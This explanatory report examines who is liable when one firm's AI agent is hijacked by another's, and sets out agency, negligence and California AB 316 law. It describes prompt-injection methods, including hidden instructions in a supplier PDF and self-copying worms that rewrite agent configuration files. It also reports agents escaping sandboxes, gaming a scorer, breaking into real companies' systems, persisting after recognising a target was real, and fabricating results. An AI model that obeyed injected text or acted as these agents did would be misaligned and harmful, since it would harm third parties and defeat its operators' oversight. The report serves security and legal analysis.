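# Who is responsible when one firm's AI agent is hijacked by another's

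## How one firm's agent can corrupt another's

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions as well as produce text. Given a task, the model plans a step, carries it out with a tool (sending an email, searching a database, placing an order), reads the result and plans the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish agents from other systems.

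Firms have begun to give agents commercial work. Walmart, for example, uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers within preset limits. In August 2026 the suppliers' side was still human, though Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension. Once both sides use agents, each firm's agent acts on what the other's writes. A fault or an attack at one firm can then cause damage through the other, including to businesses that have no agents.

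### Why an agent mistakes data for instructions

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. If a customer types a database command into the "name" box of a well-built web form, the database stores the command as a name and doesn't run it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such separation. The model receives the firm's instructions and any documents the agent has opened as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may comply. This attack, called prompt injection, plants instructions in text that an agent reads as data, so that the agent obeys them.

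Developers use markers to show the model which text came from the user and which came from an outside source, and they train the model to rank one above the other. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models process those labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. Then they gave a small open model a conversation in which every line, including the model's own earlier reasoning, was labeled as user text. The classifier still scored the reasoning at 85% for the model's own text and 2% for user text, because the style of the writing overrode the label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was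 highest.

An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not do its job, because business mail consists largely of legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built pairs of emails that differ by one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends over a redlined supplier agreement. In one version the department adds that an automated confirmation of receipt would be fine, and in the other it claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send such confirmations. The agent cannot tell from the wording whether that policy exists. It would have to reject true claims of this kind to protect itself from anyone who can write a plausible false one.

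The argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent can't check what it is told, though often it can. A purchasing agent, for example, could look up an alleged approval in its own firm's records. But agents seem not to make such checks unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, and found none where an agent went back to the source to test another agent's factual claim. David C expects defences to make attacks less likely and less damaging, but doubts that they will ever eliminate the vulnerability the way database developers eliminated theirs.

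### A quotation from Firm B

Suppose Firm A builds packaging machines and uses a purchasing agent that compares suppliers' quotations and may place orders of up to $300,000 without a human signature. Firm B sells bearings, and its sales agent answers requests for quotations. B's agent sends A's agent a PDF with prices and delivery dates. The PDF also contains hidden text, written like a notice from a purchasing department. The notice lists three orders to place with Firm C and includes instructions to keep the notice on file and attach it to all outgoing requests for quotations.

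A's agent opens the file because reading quotations is its job. Nobody has broken into anything or stolen a password. The notice enters the same text as A's real instructions, and because it sounds like it came from a purchasing department, the agent uses it to plan its next step. The agent is now hijacked, meaning that it follows an outsider's instructions instead of those of the firm that runs it.

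It then logs in to A's ordering system with its own valid credentials and places three $300,000 orders, all within its limit. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because someone without its authority gets it to use that authority for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a procurement agent in nearly the same position. There, an attacker gets in through a minor tool connected to the agent, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because the agent's identity is genuine.

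The scenario is invented, but Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, has built a similar one. In its test, a financial assistant asked a second agent for market news. The second agent supplied it but also slipped further requests into the exchange, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares its user had not ordered. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the news summary. Unit 42 sells protection against such attacks and had not observed this one outside its own tests.

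Firm C runs no agent. Its staff receive three orders from A's real account. If they write back to confirm, A's agent may well answer. So C buys steel and cuts fittings to the specification in the orders. When the invoices reach A's accounts department, A disowns them. The fittings don't suit any other customer's machines, so C loses $900,000.

Meanwhile, the notice continues to affect the agent after the quotation has been dealt with. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an attacker who gets text into those notes can steer the agent long afterwards. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a more persistent variant, in which a message leads an agent to rewrite its own configuration file. The software loads that file at the start of every session, and the model treats its contents as authoritative. Deleting B's PDF would therefore not remove the instructions the agent has already saved.

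The following week A's agent writes to forty other suppliers and attaches the notice. The cycle can start again at any supplier that runs an agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this kind of spread among simulated assistants that had private memories and no direct connection, and whose users exchanged only ordinary documents. To spread, the planted text had to survive being stored in one assistant's memory, reappear in a document written for an unrelated task, and enter the memory of the next assistant that read it. The text degrades with each copy because assistants summarise and paraphrase. The main experiments avoided this by having infected assistants send each new document to an outside server controlled by the attacker, which put back a clean copy of the text. With the server's help, the text reached most of the assistants in the larger simulations. A firm that strictly limits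 where its agents can send data would cut off the server, and the text could then spread only through the assistants' own copying.

### How the text got into the quotation

The story so far leaves out why B's agent sent the notice. There are three versions.

- **B planted it.** Someone at B wrote the notice and hid it in the quotation, perhaps to tie up C's workshop with orders that nobody would pay for.
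- **B's agent malfunctioned.** B's engineers had left a test notice among the agent's files, complete with sample orders to C, and the agent merged it into the PDF by mistake. Nobody intended any harm. A's agent still ends up obeying an outsider's text, so this counts as a hijack too.
- **B's agent was already infected.** Weeks earlier it had read a document from some other sender, stored the notice, and has attached it to its quotations ever since.

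The last version needs no further effort from the attacker. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies with live agents, an outsider planted instructions in an editable document that an agent named Ash used as its constitution. Ash then shared the document with another agent without being prompted.

A's conduct and C's loss are the same in all three versions, but B's blame differs, as does whether there is a wrongdoer further back. A may be unable to tell the versions apart, because it has only the PDF, and the records that could distinguish a lie from an accident are on B's machines. In the infected version, A also does to its forty suppliers exactly what B did to A, so a rule that is hard on B will be hard on A as soon as one of those suppliers' agents causes a loss.

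The best-known agent incidents of 2026 were not hijacks of this kind. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recounts one in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for days before anyone noticed. They did not take over an agent that Hugging Face was running and turn it on somebody else. The intrusion therefore involved only the firm whose agents did the damage and the firm that suffered it. A hijack also involves the firm whose agent was taken over, and most of the difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from that third firm.

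### The parties

Five kinds of party can be involved, and one company may fill more than one role.

- The **deploying firm** runs the hijacked agent for its own business. Here that is A.
- The **source firm** is the one whose agent passed on the corrupting content, whether on purpose, by malfunction or because of an earlier infection. Here that is B.
- The **maker** built the model or the agent product. A and B may have different makers, or the same one.
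- An **intermediary** carries, hosts or supplies agents without directing them: a cloud host, a model provider, a marketplace, an internet provider.
- The **third-party victim** suffers harm from the hijacked agent and runs none of the agents involved. Here that is C.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides the parties differently. It calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers, tool providers, users and "third party entities", meaning the merchants and sites that agents deal with. B and C would both belong to that last group. This may do little harm when deciding who should secure what, but it doesn't separate the sender of the text from the firm that lost $900,000, which matters when deciding who pays.

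### What each firm can control

How much A could have done depends on the governance it shares with B. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share.

In the simplest case, one firm governs every agent. If A and B were two divisions of one company, that company could set both agents' permissions, read both agents' logs and shut both down. It could also forbid free text between the agents and allow only fixed fields such as part number, quantity and price, which would leave far fewer places to hide a notice.

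In the next setting, several firms share rules through a contract or a marketplace's terms. A still controls its own agent and can filter incoming files, lower the $300,000 limit or require a human signature. B can do the same with its agent, but neither firm can inspect the other's. The shared agreement can partly make up for this by requiring both firms to report incidents and test their agents together. Whoever runs the marketplace can also enforce message formats, tag each piece of data with its origin, or suspend an agent that misbehaves. A cannot reverse an order alone once it has reached another firm, so Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before transactions become final.

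Open environments have no common authority. A can limit what its own agent can do, treat every incoming message as hostile, or stay away, but it cannot make B prove its identity, hand over logs or switch anything off. Even if A is careful, its agent may be infected through a public tool that many agents use and that A does not own.

A firm can also be wrong about which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed for human suppliers or customers becomes a different kind of system when one of them starts using an agent, and A may not hear about it. C governs no agent in any of the three settings, so beyond ordinary precautions such as telephoning A before cutting the steel, its protection depends on what others do.

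### Three questions, and the comparison with botnets

The first question is who pays. C bears its $900,000 loss unless the law shifts it to A, B, a maker, an intermediary or an insurer. The second is who must be told. A's forty suppliers now hold the notice, B may not know what its agent sent, and C is cutting steel. The third is who may intervene. A's cloud host might be able to halt the agent within minutes, and someone with access might delete the notice from its memory, but the agent belongs to A, which may not have agreed.

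The usual comparison is with botnets. A botnet is a group of infected computers that someone controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. The operator sends orders from a command server, and the machines send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails. The owner often notices nothing while strangers bear the harm. A is roughly in the owner's position, and C is in the strangers'. Governments, courts and internet providers have had to decide who should warn such owners and who may disconnect or clean their machines, so there is a record to learn from. The technical likeness is only partial. *AgentWorm* describes a channel through which the attacker can change infected agents' instructions at any time, much like a command server. But a notice that only copies itself from memory to document to memory has no server for the police to seize. Disconnecting a hijacked purchasing agent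 also stops the purchasing A relies on.

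## Recorded incidents and experiments

The recorded cases are of three types. In the first, one firm's agent hijacks another's, as in the quotation from Firm B, so there is both a source firm and a deploying firm. In the second, a person hijacks an agent by writing to it directly, so there is a deploying firm but no source firm. In the third, an agent breaks into a computer system with stolen passwords or through faulty software, and there may be no hijacked agent. The serious incidents of 2026 were of this third type, and all the agent-to-agent hijacks described here took place in tests.

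### Measuring spread between agents

*AgentWorm*, earlier called ClawWorm, reports the largest set of measurements. Its target was OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own machines to connect a language model to their files, messaging accounts and command line. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The researchers ran several unmodified copies on one computer, infected one agent by script and let it talk to another. They tried three routes (a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a plain message), three harmful tasks and five language models, with 50 trials of each combination and 2,250 in all.

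An attack counted as a success only if the second agent saved the planted instructions in its configuration file, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and passed the instructions on when it later received a harmless message. Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the most compliant. Those delivered through add-ons succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for messages and 51% for web pages. An infected agent could make up to three attempts, and repetition raised the success rate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% by the third.

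The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 steps, while those that used plain messages averaged 3.0 because each agent reworded the message and made it slightly vaguer. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports the same decay.

The tests of defences matter more for deciding who is responsible. In one, the researchers let the agents run only a few harmless commands. The harmful task never ran, but the agents still saved the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. *AgentWorm* calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Firm A could thus have locked its agent out of the ordering system and placed no false orders, but still have infected its forty suppliers without noticing anything wrong in its own systems.

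One setting did stop the spread. It runs the agent's tools in a sealed container and discards any changes when the session ends, and no attack succeeded with it on. The researchers then checked 50 configuration files from real installations that users had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the setting on. People who publish their configuration files may be less careful than most, so the true share of installations that use it could be higher.

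These rates probably overstate what would happen outside the laboratory. The test agents ran on default settings, with little other traffic to process and no human nearby to question a request from a colleague's assistant to edit a configuration file. *AgentWorm* acknowledges these limits. It also projects that an outbreak could infect about 95% of 40,000 agents. That projection deserves much less weight than the trials, because it applies the laboratory rates to a population in which every agent meets five others per round.

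### A network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) used more than 100 agents, each working for a particular person, that had already spent weeks on an internal platform. They posted in a forum, messaged each other, traded goods and voted on each other's posts.

To test whether an attack could spread between agents, an attacker sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game. The message asked for its user's private data and told the agent to forward the game to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group received the message and gave up their users' data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 language model calls, which the agents' users paid for.

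The figure of six differs from Microsoft Research's later statement that single messages had spread through more than 100 agents. In the original account, more than 100 is the number of agents on the whole platform.

In another test, the attacker never contacted the target, an agent called Bob. It told another agent, Charlie, to act as Bob's "onboarding buddy" and report back. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire, so Bob received nothing in the attacker's words. Over five messages, Bob handed over its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. If B's agent had rewritten the notice to A in this way, A could have traced its copy of the text only as far back as B.

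Some agents became harder to fool. A few started posting unprompted warnings, and one wrote a privacy manifesto that other agents later echoed when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research treats this only as an early sign. The whole platform was internal to one company, so investigators could read every agent's messages, but firms A and B would not have that access to each other's agents.

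### What people got single agents to do

*Agents of Chaos* deals mostly with people who hijack agents. In early 2026 twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and free use of their own machines. The paper describes eleven cases, most of them failures, and five further attempts that did not go as planned.

Ash, the agent whose "constitution" an outsider could edit, fared worst. The outsider added invented holidays to the document, each with its own rules of conduct. On one of these holidays, Ash emailed another agent to try to get that agent to shut down. The outsider also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed researchers from the chat server. Ash shared the document with a second agent, which could have led to one agent hijacking another, but the case study does not report that the second agent obeyed the document.

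In a later case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency. Within minutes, Ash sent a false accusation against a named man to its entire mailing list. This case is the closest in *Agents of Chaos* to C's position, because the accused man ran no agent and had no dealings with Ash.

Other attempts failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system notice on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. The notice contained encoded instructions for every agent that read it. The agent decoded them, described them as an attempt to extract data, and refused to post. This one refusal offers little reassurance, because several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded in a new private channel. The case studies show that such incidents can happen, but not how often they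 do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident to extend beyond a laboratory began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal server that ran a program called Artifactory.

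The tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for one another on the package server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the material, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

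OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and fixed the flaw, and tests resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same program.

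Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents found a container, a walled-off computing environment, on 9 July that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own platform was not breached. The agents took full control of the container and used it as their base. They also used leaked credentials to enter a user's account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, and kept stolen data and attack files there.

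On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day agents uploaded a dataset built to exploit faults in Hugging Face's processing software. It made the company's servers reveal passwords, and a later version made them run commands. Within 13 hours of the first command the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had also copied four private code repositories and a private benchmark file from a user's account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents took a total of 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that most of them failed.

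About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that they had already worked out how to generate the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check that they had reached each answer by the intended method, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

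The malicious dataset exploited faulty software, not an agent at Hugging Face, but two parts of the incident come close to a hijack. OpenAI names messages between agents as one cause, because they drew other agents away from their assigned tasks. One agent did this especially often, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was running. The mechanism resembles the spread in the laboratory tests, but all these agents were OpenAI's, so no outsider or other firm was redirecting them.

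OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through a container that a Modal customer had left unsecured, much as a botnet's operator uses an infected home computer. The customer is the party in the incident most like Firm A, except that it lost control of a container rather than an agent with authority to spend money.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Forlini's timeline and OpenAI's report together cover July. The August dates come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

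| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an autonomous agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
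| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory and says that its agents entered four accounts on four services; Reuters reports the Modal connection |
| 29 July | Hugging Face amends its account to say that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR publishes its own |

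Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, says that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, removed the intruder and gone public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. The alert that led to OpenAI's discovery was about agents in the test environment attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's.

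### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation during an exercise to find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

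In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but continued. In another incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

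The remaining incident is the most relevant to source firms. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, believing that the registry was part of the exercise. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to get further into its systems. Claude had not known that the company existed. Like C, the company was harmed by something that two other parties had set up, but its scanner ran ordinary program code and was not an agent following instructions in a text.

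Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered third-party systems in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The full scan of the 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and, Anthropic reports, no others as severe.

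Such cases belong to a wider class in which agents depart from their instructions without outside help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated their results. These incidents are relevant to how far a firm can trust its own agent, but they provide little evidence about what happens when somebody else's agent corrupts it.

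### How many clean cases there are

In a clear case, one firm's agent would plant instructions and another firm's agent would obey them during ordinary business.

| Case | Type | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWorm*: an infected agent passes instructions to the next | Agent hijacks agent | Laboratory |
| Microsoft Research: the relay game | A person hijacks the first agent, and agents hijack the rest | Internal test platform |
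| Microsoft Research: the "onboarding buddy" | Person hijacks agent | Internal test platform |
| *Agents of Chaos*: the editable constitution | Person hijacks agent, which shares the document | Laboratory |
| *Agents of Chaos*: the false accusation | Person hijacks agent | Laboratory |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and in the Modal customer's container | Agent breaks into a system | Real companies |
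| Anthropic's four incidents | Agent breaks into a system | Real organisations |

None of the incidents at real companies is a clear case of one firm's AI agent being hijacked by another's. Unit 42's financial assistant, which bought shares at another agent's prompting, would have come close, but it was a test.

That zero is weak evidence that such hijacks don't happen. A hijacked agent's logs look ordinary, so a firm could easily mistake a false order for a bad decision by its agent. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had failed to notice intrusions that used basic, well-known techniques. OpenAI didn't notice an attack by hundreds of its own agents until after the victim had gone public. A hijack carried out through one hidden paragraph in a supplier's quotation would be harder to spot than either.

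## The case for charging the firm that runs the hijacked agent

If its invoices go unpaid, C would naturally claim against A, because the three orders came from A's account and C has never heard of B. C may never learn that the hidden notice existed, since the quotation containing it went to A. The case for letting C's claim succeed starts with how much of the situation A arranged.

A chose to have an agent do its purchasing, and it decided what the agent could do when somebody at A set the $300,000 limit and issued the login. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) illustrates how much that second decision matters with an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its coding agent hit a credential problem while working in a test area. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage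 volume, which erased the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform didn't ask for confirmation. Nobody hijacked that agent, but a hijacker would have had the same token available, and no written rule would have limited the damage.

No one can sell A an agent that is immune to prompt injection. If some hijacks will get through whatever A does, the total harm depends on how many agents firms run and how much authority they give them. A makes both choices for its own agents and keeps the savings, while C has no say in either. If C bears the losses, A's purchasing looks cheaper than it is, and A has less reason to ask whether the agent needs a $300,000 limit.

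A can also pursue B more easily than C can, because A has the PDF, its agent's logs and a business relationship with B. A can still sue B after paying C, so the loss need not stay with A. It may well stay there if B is insolvent or untraceable, and people who favour charging A have to accept that. They answer that somebody must bear the risk of B's insolvency, and that A at least chose to deal with B.

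### Whose orders were they?

C's best legal route is probably to argue that A placed the orders. Agency law determines when one party's acts bind another, the principal. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an article by the American law firm Venable, sets out the usual grounds. The principal may have authorised the act (actual authority), led outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent had authority (apparent authority), or accepted an unauthorised act afterwards (ratification). A disowned the orders when the invoices arrived, so ratification won't help C unless A had known of them earlier and let them stand.

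Apparent authority is more promising. In the English case of Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a client into signing over her property to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although it had gained nothing, because it had put the clerk in a position to do that kind of business with clients. By the same reasoning, if B fooled a human buyer at A into ordering fittings, the order would normally bind A. An order from a thief who forged A's letterhead normally would not, because A had done nothing to make C trust the thief.

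A hijacked agent looks more like the fooled buyer. A gave it the account and the job of placing orders, and each order was within its limit. A would reply that nobody can fool a program, and that an outsider simply used A's software as a forger uses letterhead. Venable notes that American courts have yet to rule definitively on whether a company is responsible for what its AI agent does outside the limits the company intended. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets a program form a contract with a person even if no human reviewed the program's actions. But under that Act an electronic order binds a firm only if the order was the firm's own act, which A denies.

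The ruling lawyers cite most often is Canadian. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. More importantly, nobody had tampered with the chatbot. The ruling is good authority against a firm that blames its own software for a mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the firm is liable when an outsider planted the mistake.

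### Victims who never dealt with the firm

Agency law helps C because C received an order and relied on it. The man whom the agent Ash falsely accused in *Agents of Chaos* had received nothing to rely on, so someone in his position needs a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract.

The claim most generous to the victim would be vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. If an impostor's convincing call led a press officer to send out a false accusation, the employer would normally be liable. There are two difficulties in applying this to an AI agent. First, vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent is not a legal person that can commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute,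 treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Second, employers are generally not liable when an employee acts independently, with no intention of serving them. A deceived employee still means to serve the employer and a bribed one may not, but courts have no settled way of attributing either state of mind to a program.

So it matters whether a court treats the agent as an employee or a tool. An employer is liable for what a deceived employee does even if the employer wasn't careless, while the owner of a tool that somebody else has misused generally pays only if the owner was at fault. People who call an agent "just a tool" usually mean to be hard on the firm that uses it, but in a hijack the label may make the firm less likely to be held liable.

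That leaves negligence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for California's legislature, the victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach was the legal cause of the injury. A defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. A would struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable, because several governments' cyber security agencies have published warnings about it. Whether an unsigned $300,000 order is an unreasonable risk depends on what care a court expects of firms that run agents.

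The breach may be easier to prove than it sounds, because courts need not always understand a system's inner workings, as the law professor Anat Lior told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Three unwanted orders are weaker evidence of fault, because a hijack can get past a careful firm. Lior also thinks AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that firms that host or deploy their models should share it when their own choices contributed to the harm. On that view, A would owe something for the limit it set, but not necessarily the whole $900,000.

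Hacking laws fit badly when a hijacked agent enters a victim's systems, because A did not intend the access. The main US federal statute requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally, as the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reported in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

In 2025 the California Legislature passed AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists the section as in force as of January 2026.

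The Children's Advocacy Institute, a sponsor of AB 316, argued in *Request for Signature* (2025) that victims would have no recourse without the bill, because an AI system has no insurance or bank account. It compared AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. But the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant is known to have successfully blamed the AI, and cites Air Canada's failed attempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise described the bill as removing a theoretical defence without changing the basis of liability. A victim still has to prove negligence, or whatever else the claim requires.

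Amendments in September 2025 narrowed the bill. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even where it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's share of the blame. The amendments addressed this concern by preserving a defendant's ability to dispute causation and foreseeability and to present evidence of the fault of "any other person or entity". An earlier committee analysis had described the bill as meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, but the enacted text lets them argue something close to that.

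The prohibition hardly affects A. It bars the defence that the agent acted by itself, whereas A's whole case is that somebody else's text was steering the agent. A can still argue that B's quotation contained the instructions, that nobody could have expected this from a bearings supplier, and that B should pay. Section 1714.46 permits all three arguments, and the ordinary law of negligence determines whether they succeed.

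AB 316 is least clear when two firms' agents interact and no human meant any harm. Suppose B's agent merged the test notice into the quotation by mistake. A and B have both used AI that allegedly harmed C, so neither may plead that its own agent acted autonomously. A would probably be free to plead that B's agent did, because the wording most naturally covers only AI that the defendant itself developed, modified or used. But the statute preserves evidence about the fault of other persons and entities, and B's agent is presumably neither. A would have to show that B as a firm was at fault, for example because its engineers handled test files carelessly. If B had been careful, there might be nobody else to blame, and C might have no claim against anyone. AB 316 does not fill that gap, since it creates no liability of its own.

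### "The man who wielded the hammer"

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, as quoted in WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents for as long as he is chairman. He said that when AI companies had described agents as breaking loose, the audit trails would show that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded that responsibility belongs to "the man who wielded the hammer".

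Ferguson was talking about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and his account is too simple even for those cases. In July, OpenAI told its agents to solve security exercises, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. His account fits hijacks even less well. A's audit trail would show that the agent followed instructions, and that those instructions came in text from B. If whoever gives the instruction is holding the hammer, then Ferguson's principle makes whoever wrote the notice responsible. It makes A responsible only if supplying the hammer and leaving it within reach is enough, which is an argument about negligence.

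Brinsa describes the remarks as the chairman's enforcement instinct, with no rule, statute or court decision behind them. He also recalls that in 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be held responsible for a customer's misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the customer's unlawful purpose. That reasoning would help a firm whose agent an outsider has misused. Whatever the FTC does, the statute it enforces gives C no right to sue.

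### What the owners of infected computers owed

Long before AI agents, lawyers argued over whether the owners of hijacked computers should pay for damage done with them. In February 2000, a teenager in Montreal knocked Yahoo, eBay, CNN and other large websites offline by flooding them with traffic from computers he had broken into. He could not have paid for the damage, but the owners of some of those computers, including universities, could have paid at least part of it.

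Margaret Jane Radin took up the question in *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks: Who Pays?* (2001). Stephen Henderson and Matthew Yarbrough went further in *Suing the Insecure?* (2002), arguing that courts should recognise a duty to strangers to secure one's computer. Writers called this "downstream liability" because the victim is downstream of the computer that the attacker took over. In *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime* (2005), Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig wanted to hold the companies that sold insecure software liable instead.

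Supporters of a duty on owners could look to the stolen-car cases. In Ross v. Hartman (1943), a driver left his employer's truck unlocked in a public alley in Washington, D.C., with the key in the ignition. Within two hours someone drove it off and ran a person over. A local ordinance forbade leaving a vehicle that way, and the federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. The thief's probable crime did not excuse the owner, because the ordinance was meant partly to prevent careless driving by thieves.

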